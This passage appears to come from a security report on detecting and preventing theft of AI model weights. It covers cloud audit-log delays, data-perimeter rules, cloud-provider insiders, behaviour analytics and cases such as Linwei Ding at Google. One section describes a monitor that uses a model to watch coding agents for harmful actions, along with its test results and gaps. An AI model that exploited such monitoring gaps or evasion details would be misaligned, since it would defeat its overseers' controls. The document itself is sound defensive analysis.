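Counting requests is also of little use. CloudTrail's optional Insights feature logs an event when an account's use of the control plane differs significantly from its usual pattern, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. That could reveal an intruder who runs thousands of searches, but one extra snapshot hardly changes the total.

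The detector therefore has to classify the request itself, which is hard because thefts are so rare. Suppose the example lab's staff and software make a million control-plane requests a day, and a single-request theft happens once every 1,000 days. A detector that catches the theft but wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless requests would raise 10 false alarms a day, or 10,000 for every theft, giving it a precision of about 0.01%.

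The lab could do much better with a written rule that raises an alarm whenever someone gives an outside account access to the weights. If the lab legitimately does this four times a year, the rule produces about 11 false alarms in 1,000 days. Precision is then about 8%, and an analyst can easily check every alarm. The rule works because the lab knows which accounts belong to it, so it doesn't have to infer from past behaviour whether a destination is suspicious.

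Learned detection is more useful when the destination looks legitimate or the thief's other actions leave traces. GuardDuty has separate alarms for unusual attempts to explore a customer's resources or turn off logging, and it can group related requests from one user. But suppose a program copies checkpoints between the lab's sites every day. If a thief changed only the destination, the user, location and operation could all match the program's history. The factors AWS names do not include the account that receives the data, although its list is not complete.

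Public evidence of GuardDuty's accuracy is limited. AWS reported that a new version of its learned alarms produced over 50% fewer alerts about unusual account activity while covering much more activity. It did not give a false positive rate with that figure. In the example above, halving the false alarms without missing any thefts would raise precision from 0.01% to 0.02%.

### How late the records arrive

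AWS says CloudTrail delivers its logs within about five minutes on average but does not guarantee this. For *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Sam Cox (2023) of the security company Tracebit measured the delay in the company's own AWS accounts over one week. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of records arrived within slightly more than five. Fewer than one in 3,000 took over 10 minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. Other companies' delays may differ, and Cox measured only delivery to storage, one of several ways to receive the records.

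Copying the example lab's weights at 100 Gbit/s would take 2 minutes 40 seconds, finishing at about the time the average record arrived. At 10 Gbit/s, the thief would have about 19% of the weights after five minutes. The lab would then have 22 minutes to investigate and respond, which is little time for a person. Insights is slower. AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files* says Insights events typically arrive within 30 minutes of the unusual activity, and the first can take up to 36 hours after a customer turns the feature on.

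Cox also found that nearly all records from a rarely used region (a group of data centres in one area) took the full five minutes. Turning off regions that the lab doesn't use would remove those delays and leave fewer places to watch.

### The 38 TB that Microsoft left reachable

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on the code-sharing site GitHub so that people could download open-source models for image recognition. The link should have given access only to those models, but by mistake it gave full control of an entire storage account, including 38 TB of private files. That is 19 times the size of the example lab's weights.

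The private files included backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages in them. Anyone with the link could also have changed or deleted files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models that other researchers were downloading. The link was due to expire in October 2021, but Microsoft's researchers extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the link in June 2023, almost three years after it was published, and Microsoft disabled it two days later.

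Microsoft (2023) said the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company's account mentions anyone else downloading the private files, but over those three years someone could have taken all 38 TB by downloading about 36 GB a day.

Microsoft could not have detected its researchers creating the link from Azure's normal records. The user's own computer creates this kind of link by signing it with the storage account's key, so Azure has no event to record. An administrator who inspects the storage account will still see it marked as private. MITRE ATT&CK recommends detecting the creation of access links, but defenders have to find this type some other way. Wiz suggests first preventing people from obtaining the key, then replacing it, which disables every existing link signed with the old one.

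Microsoft also had a scanner that searched its public code for links of this kind. The scanner found this one, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive, so the exposure continued. The company says it has fixed the cause but does not explain whether a person or a program made the mistake.

Microsoft had a similar problem with PC Manager, a Windows maintenance program. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes two ways attackers could have used over-permissive links to replace the program with a malicious version. The researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft and don't describe any actual attack.

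### Rules that refuse the copy

A copy inside the cloud can finish within minutes, so preventing it is safer than relying on an alarm. The provider checks every request before carrying it out, so a customer can write rules that refuse certain requests even from accounts that otherwise have permission. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes a "data perimeter", a set of rules meant to ensure that only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. The table shows how the example lab might combine such rules with separate control of its encryption keys.

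| Rule | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's accounts may use only storage that the lab owns | A stolen account that writes weights to the thief's storage | Copies to a poorly protected account inside the lab |
| Only the lab's accounts may use its storage | An outside account that reads the weights directly | Reads by a stolen lab account |
| Requests must come from the lab's networks | A thief who uses a stolen login on an outside computer | A thief who controls a machine inside the lab |
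| Only approved accounts may use the encryption key | An outside account that opens an encrypted copy | A server that already has permission to decrypt the weights |

The first two rules control different sides of a transfer. AWS has one type of policy that limits which resources a customer's identities can reach and another that limits which identities can reach a customer's resources. To apply the first rule, the provider checks whether the lab owns the destination and refuses the request if it doesn't. This works even if the thief has a valid login, regardless of how much data they copy or how quickly.

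Google Cloud has a similar control called a service perimeter, which can block users from copying a file to a public storage bucket outside the perimeter. Google presents this as a complement to limits on network egress, since those limits may still allow traffic to Google's own services.

The lab has to check that its rules cover every method of copying. Sharing a snapshot, for example, changes permissions on something the lab already owns, so a rule based only on who owns the resource may allow it. The lab would need another rule forbidding sharing with outside accounts. AWS also warns that some services don't support all of its policy types, and that using certain network conditions with unsupported services can have unintended results.

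Separate control of encryption keys adds protection if another rule fails. If the lab's storage team can share snapshots but only its security team can grant access to the key, a thief who takes over a storage engineer's account can send an encrypted snapshot to an outside account but can't decrypt it. This protection is lost if one administrator can both share snapshots and grant key access, or if the thief takes over a server that runs the model, because that server must be able to use the decrypted weights.

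A perimeter often needs exceptions. AWS notes that a company may need to let business partners through, and a lab that serves its model from several clouds has to send the weights to each of them. An intruder who gains full control of the cloud environment, as criminals did in one of the break-ins Anthropic described, could also rewrite the perimeter's rules. To guard against this, a lab could allow rule changes only from a separate account, require a second person to approve them, and set an alarm on every change.

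Anthropic lists several controls of this type. Its cloud storage restrictions use policies enforced by the cloud provider to prevent anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Its network source policies refuse operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved locations, even when the login is valid. This is meant to make stolen access tokens useless on an attacker's own computers. Privileged cloud users must also log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session. However, an hour would be long enough to share a snapshot with an outside account, which could keep copying it after the session ended. The storage restrictions therefore matter more against this kind of theft than the time limit.

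### The provider's own staff

These rules all depend on the cloud provider enforcing them honestly. Someone at the provider with direct access to the machines may not need the customer's control plane, so the customer's audit logs might contain no record of the copying. The customer can't solve this by training a better detector on the same logs.

In late 2025, a public critic of Anthropic argued that the company was probably breaking its own security commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and the critic argued that a team with a senior executive's backing at one of these companies could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, putting the chance that any of the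 three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%, but objected that Anthropic had promised protection it could not provide.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud deployments, with no exceptions for partners. Another employee said the policy did not cover the scenario, because a May 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined by their access to systems that process model weights. The employee thought "insider" could naturally include people at a partner company, as it does in some official security guidance. The critic thought most readers would take it to mean Anthropic's own employees, and pointed out that the policy discussed suppliers separately.

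The staff member later said they had understood the exclusion to mean people authorised to access the weights, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems. This narrower reading makes the exclusion easier to defend, but it weakens the reply to the critic. A data-centre manager who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to handle the weights would no longer be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would cover an attempted theft by that manager. The staff member thought such people would find it quite difficult to steal the weights but was not certain.

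The two sides also disagreed about how much physical access helps. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine that claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. The critic also cited an Anthropic paper on what secure data centres would need as a sign that current ones fell short. A design that stops administrators from logging in protects well against ordinary misuse, but it gives less assurance against a skilled team that can modify the machine.

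Anthropic's February 2026 report again lists corporate espionage among the threats that the company's protections address. It keeps the same definition of sophisticated insiders, without specifying whether a cloud provider's staff count. On a literal reading, many data-centre staff have the access that the definition describes, so whether they count depends on what "insider" means. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by naming cloud partners in the definition. To detect a theft of this kind, it would still need evidence from the provider's own monitoring, or from hardware that can show whether someone has tampered with it.

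## Employees and stolen accounts with valid access

A developer's researchers often need the weights for their work, so a thief who uses one of their accounts can open the files without breaking any access rule. Companies look for this kind of theft with user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), which applies anomaly detection to the actions of accounts and machines.

User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) often treats account theft by outsiders and weight theft by employees as the same problem. An outsider who steals an account uses it differently from its owner, because the outsider doesn't know the owner's habits and wants different things. An employee who steals weights keeps using the account in much the usual way, and the theft looks ordinary compared with that employee's own history.

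### How UEBA scores an account

The software first has to work out which records belong to the same person. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes how Google combined badge scans, the network addresses of logins and two-factor authentication records in one database. Automated tools and analysts checked this database for risks. If an employee's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the security team received an "Impossible Location Signal".

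Besides written rules, user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) has a learned part, which typically starts with the account's own history, such as its usual hours, machines and data volumes. It then compares the account with those of colleagues in similar roles, which helps with new employees who have little history. It also maps which accounts use which resources, to detect when someone opens a project that none of their close colleagues has touched.

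Finally, the software combines the results into a risk score. One simple way is to score each comparison by how rare the day's activity is, with 1 point for one day in 10, 2 points for one in 100 and 3 for one in 1,000. (The points are the negative base-10 logarithm of that share of days.) The table applies this to three invented days at the example lab.

| Comparison | Outsider uses a stolen account | Researcher starts a new project | Researcher steals a checkpoint |
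|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 1 in 1,000 (3.0) | 1 in 200 (2.3) | 1 in 5 (0.7) |
| Colleagues in similar roles | 1 in 100 (2.0) | 1 in 10 (1.0) | 1 in 4 (0.6) |
| Links to resources | 1 in 100 (2.0) | 1 in 200 (2.3) | 1 in 2 (0.3) |
| Risk score | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

With an alarm threshold of 5, the lab catches the outsider, raises a false alarm about the new project and misses the malicious researcher. If the three comparisons were independent, the lab's 400 researchers would together cause about one false alarm every three days. The real rate would be higher, because a new project changes all three at once. To catch the malicious researcher, the lab would have to lower the threshold to 1.6, which under the same assumption of independence would flag about 115 innocent researchers every day.

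Adding up anomaly scores over several months, as CUSUM does with traffic, won't reliably catch a researcher who steals weights during normal work, because that researcher may never score higher than an honest colleague.

Stolen accounts are easier to detect. Hopper, for example, is designed to catch them by looking for people who switch accounts. But a thief who controls the employee's own laptop also has its address and approved status, and can study the employee's habits before doing anything unusual.

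### Why AI researchers are hard to model

Copying 2 TB of data at midnight would be very unusual for an accountant, but an AI researcher may do it twice a month, because experiments often start from a checkpoint and a training run can fail at any hour. Researchers also often change projects and collaborators. Comparing them with their colleagues is less useful than comparing staff in a large sales department, because a research team may have only one person who does a particular job.

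AI agents make personal histories even less reliable. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's staff increasingly use coding agents that work autonomously, and occasionally run small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision. An agent working under its user's account may read hundreds of files at four in the morning while the user is asleep. A developer can reduce this confusion by giving each agent a separate account and recording who started the agent.

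### Two copies of the same checkpoint

Suppose Nora and Tom both adapt models for new tasks at the example lab, and each has copied about two checkpoints a month for the past year. One Tuesday at 11 p.m., each requests the same 2 TB checkpoint, Nora for an experiment and Tom to steal it.

| Recorded feature | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Size and time | 2 TB at 11 p.m. | The same |
| Personal history | Two checkpoints a month | The same |
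| Stated reason | An experiment | The same |
| Approval | A colleague agrees | The same |
| First destination | The research cluster | The same |
| Next use | A training job loads it within a day | No job loads it |
| Later movement | None, and she deletes it after two weeks | Parts of it appear on a machine that can reach the internet |

No recorded feature differs when they make the copies. They differ only in intent, which a better algorithm can't recover from the log, so the lab has to wait for the last two rows to tell them apart.

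Tom can remove the difference in "next use" by also running a real experiment. He must still move the weights again, because a copy on the research cluster is no use to him outside the company. The lab should therefore track each approved copy until someone deletes it, and require a separate explanation each time it is moved or copied again.

Checking only the copies that leave the cluster gives analysts fewer events to investigate. If all 400 researchers copied two checkpoints a month, the lab would have about 26,000 copies in 1,000 days, of which perhaps one would be a theft. If honest researchers moved 1% of the copies out of the cluster for good reasons, the lab would have one movement to check every four days, and an analyst could ask the researcher about each one.

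### The CERT dataset

Researchers have few records of real insiders because companies seldom share them. Many use synthetic data from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University that simulates the logins, emails, web browsing, file activity and removable drive use of an imaginary company. The widely used release 4.2 covers about 17 months and 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious. The later release 6.2 has 4,000 employees, of whom only five are malicious.

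Detectors that do well in tests can still flag innocent people. Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood reported in *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020) that a classifier found up to 85% of malicious insiders with a false positive rate of 0.78%. If that rate applied to the example lab's 400 researchers, about three innocent people would be flagged. In a 2017 paper, Tuor and colleagues tested deep-learning detectors trained without labelled attacks. Malicious events in release 6.2 scored, on average, higher than about 95.5% of activity. In a company of 4,000 people with one score each per day, about 180 people would still rank above that level every day.

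These results are unlikely to carry over to weight theft. Release 4.2 has three scenarios. In the first, an employee who has never used removable drives or worked late starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. In the second, an employee looks for a new job and starts copying far more data to a thumb drive than before. In the third, a disgruntled administrator installs software that records a supervisor's keystrokes, then uses the supervisor's account to send an alarming email to the whole company.

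Each scenario involves a sudden change in behaviour, which gives an advantage to detectors that look for one. None resembles the case of Tom, whose theft begins with something he does twice a month. The imaginary company also has no AI researchers, and a computer program simulates its honest employees using a model of how office workers behave. As with the DARPA evaluations, good results depend partly on how well the program imitates unusual but harmless activity.

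Precision, the share of flagged employees who are malicious, also depends on how common malicious employees are. In release 4.2, 7% of employees are malicious, and Le and colleagues' error rates would give a precision of about 89%. If one employee in 4,000 were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of less than 3%, by Bayes' rule.

### AI systems that examine staff activity

Public results from real organisations are much scarcer, and those from 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence of how often monitoring catches a malicious employee. The most detailed figures from an AI developer are for a monitor at Anthropic, which uses Claude Opus 4.5 to look for harmful actions by its own coding agents during employees' work, rather than for malicious employees. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor runs on at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands, and also reads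 the earlier actions in the session.

The monitor flags about 10,000 items a week. A second model removes common kinds of false positive, a summarising tool analyses the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, and 98–100% of attacks in two smaller sets from outside researchers. It also caught all five real sessions that Anthropic had edited to include an attack.

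Those are good detection rates, but the simulated attacker was an AI agent. An employee who told an agent to copy the weights somewhere unusual might set off the same monitor, but the agent's record would not include commands the employee typed by hand. The tests also did not include the second model, which filters the alarms and might discard some real attacks.

Anthropic's CLUE can search staff messages and documents as well as logs, so it could help check whether a project really needs the checkpoint, which is what distinguishes Nora from Tom. Its published false positive figures cover security alerts in general, so they don't show how well it recognises a dishonest colleague. An employee can also leave believable messages about a fictitious project more easily than an outsider can.

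### Linwei Ding at Google

In the best-documented insider theft from an AI developer, a Google employee named Ding took documents about chips and software, not model weights. Google had hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, so he had permission to read much of what he took. The table gives the main dates alleged in the US Department of Justice's indictment.

| Date | Event |
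|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of these uploads, which total more than 1,000 files |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files from China to a second personal account, and Google detects it |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
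| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he presented himself as a start-up's chief executive in Beijing, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads |

Google discovered the main theft about 19 months after the first upload. Ding had copied text from the files into a note-taking app and turned the notes into PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection, according to the indictment. A jury heard evidence that he took more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. Even at 1 MB a page, that is 2 GB, or about 6 MB a day over the period of the main uploads, which is far too little for an egress detector or a bandwidth cap to stop.

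Google's logs had held evidence of Ding's uploads since 2022, but its staff found it only when they searched his network history. The December alarm gave them a reason to look, but Ding gave an innocent explanation, and Google apparently did not find the earlier files until it learned about his company three weeks later. A security team that gets an alarm about an employee should therefore search that person's older activity before accepting an explanation. AI investigators could make it practical to do this after every alarm.

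The delay may have mattered because, according to prosecutors, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned. Cutting off his work account on 8 December would not by itself have prevented the download, since the files were already in his personal account, but Google could have involved the police sooner.

Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on three days in December while Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans. A UEBA system that relied on the badge records would have placed him in the wrong country. But the false scans could also have triggered the Impossible Location Signal if he used Google's network from China on those days. The indictment does not name the tool that raised the December alarm.

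In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge later let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). In September, he was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

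Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but it went unnoticed for over a year at a company with extensive monitoring. One case can't show how often such thefts succeed, but this one suggests that similar monitoring might miss a more careful thief.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Some insider conduct leaves almost no trace in account activity. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device behind a conference room television. OpenAI found the device and said it used its own models to understand it and identify who planted it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source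 code or customer data.

The engineer was charged only with intercepting oral communications and pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report citing *The Wall Street Journal*. A judge later allowed his release on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

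The complaint also alleges that he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars. Account monitoring could record those questions, but employees ask them every day. The stronger evidence in the complaint is physical, including camera footage of him near the room and, after OpenAI installed another camera, inside it. OpenAI's models may have sped up the investigation, but it began because someone found an object, not because of unusual account activity.

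A microphone might pick up a password or a research idea, but it can't capture terabytes of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that research ideas can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Experts in the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

### How access rules shrink the problem

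A developer can make detection with UEBA much easier by limiting what a valid account can do. The next table compares how three of Anthropic's controls affect a malicious employee and an outsider with a stolen account.

| Control | Outsider with a stolen account | Malicious employee |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves access to weights | Must persuade a colleague to approve a request the real owner never made | Must deceive or recruit a colleague |
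| Privileged cloud sessions end after an hour | Loses a stolen session quickly | Simply logs in again |
| Only approved company devices can connect | Must take over a company laptop | Already has one |

Short sessions and approved devices do little against an employee, so a lab has to rely mainly on two-person approval. A colleague can prevent a theft by refusing the request, and the detector has fewer events to judge. If all 400 of the example lab's researchers could read the weights at any time, the lab would have to assess 400 accounts every day. If they had to request access each time, and made 20 requests a week, an analyst could spend ten minutes on each one in a little over three hours a week. Anthropic likewise says that two-party control makes access to weights easier to monitor.

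Approval protects the weights only if the second person thinks about the request. Anthropic's staff do a similar check when they review certain commands before a coding agent runs them, but the review appears to be weak even against simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is probably because nearly all the commands are harmless, so people stop being careful. Someone who approves 20 legitimate requests a week could easily become careless too.

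Requiring a second person's approval gives less protection if the requester can choose the approver. If one employee in 200 were willing to help a thief, the chance that two people picked at random would both be willing is 1 in 40,000. But a thief who can pick the approver will ask a friend, much as Ding asked a colleague to scan his badge. The lab could assign approvers at random from another team, although they would be less able to judge whether the experiment made sense.

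A restricted interface like the one RAND suggests would remove many requests for the whole checkpoint, because colleagues who only want to test the model's answers could use the interface instead. Nora may still need it all for her experiment.

### Which insiders ASL-3 leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic said its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for protecting weights aimed to stop "basic insiders", but not sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. It explained in 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

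"Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill, so an employee who could request weights would count as sophisticated even if they stole them as clumsily as Ding did. Another passage in Anthropic's February 2026 report excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", but doesn't mention people who can only request temporary access. The difference matters for a researcher like Tom, who has to request each checkpoint.

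The people covered by this exclusion are still subject to two-person approval and to Anthropic's security monitoring, which is designed to catch malicious employees as well as outside attackers. But the company does not claim that these measures would stop them, so ASL-3 is not evidence that they would.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place formal insider-threat programmes at the third of five security levels for research secrets, and think companies could reach that level without radically restructuring. The two highest levels involve much more intrusive measures, such as government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and some of these measures might need a government's help.

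### Privacy and trust

UEBA requires a company to collect a lot of data about its staff. Login times can reveal illness or a new baby, and badge records show who spends time with whom. A system that reads messages to explain alarms exposes even more. The data can also be sensitive for customers. A small minority of Anthropic's employees opted out of its agent monitor, some because they used the agent with user data that needed privacy protections the monitor could not yet provide.

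For model weights, the company can answer much of this objection by monitoring the files instead of the people. It needs to know who copied a checkpoint and where the copy went, but not that person's daily routine. Protecting research ideas is harder to reconcile with privacy because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, ideas exist in conversations and documents, and protecting them restricts more of people's daily work.

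False alarms also do more harm when they concern a person, because a wrongly suspected researcher may permanently lose a colleague's trust, while a wrongly suspected machine can restart an hour later. Some signals would cast suspicion on certain groups more often. Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, Iran and some other countries, and a detector that treated such trips as a warning sign would repeatedly flag people who visit family there. A developer could restrict what any employee can do from abroad without raising the risk score of everyone who travels. It could also hide names from analysts until other evidence justifies an investigation.

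Monitoring may also discourage staff from reporting wrongdoing. An employee who collects documents about a dangerous product may look exactly like someone preparing to sell them, and the CERT scenario in which an employee uploads data to WikiLeaks could describe either. This is a serious objection to broad monitoring of documents and messages, but a much weaker one to strict control of weights, because a whistleblower rarely needs a copy of a 2 TB file to show what a company has done.

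The people who run the monitoring also need supervision, since they can read everyone else's records and may know which actions raise no alarm. The lab could require a second person to approve searches of a colleague's history, and let staff representatives outside the security team inspect the log of those searches. Requiring approval would slightly slow an urgent investigation, so the lab might allow an analyst to block a transfer immediately and then ask for permission to search the person's history.
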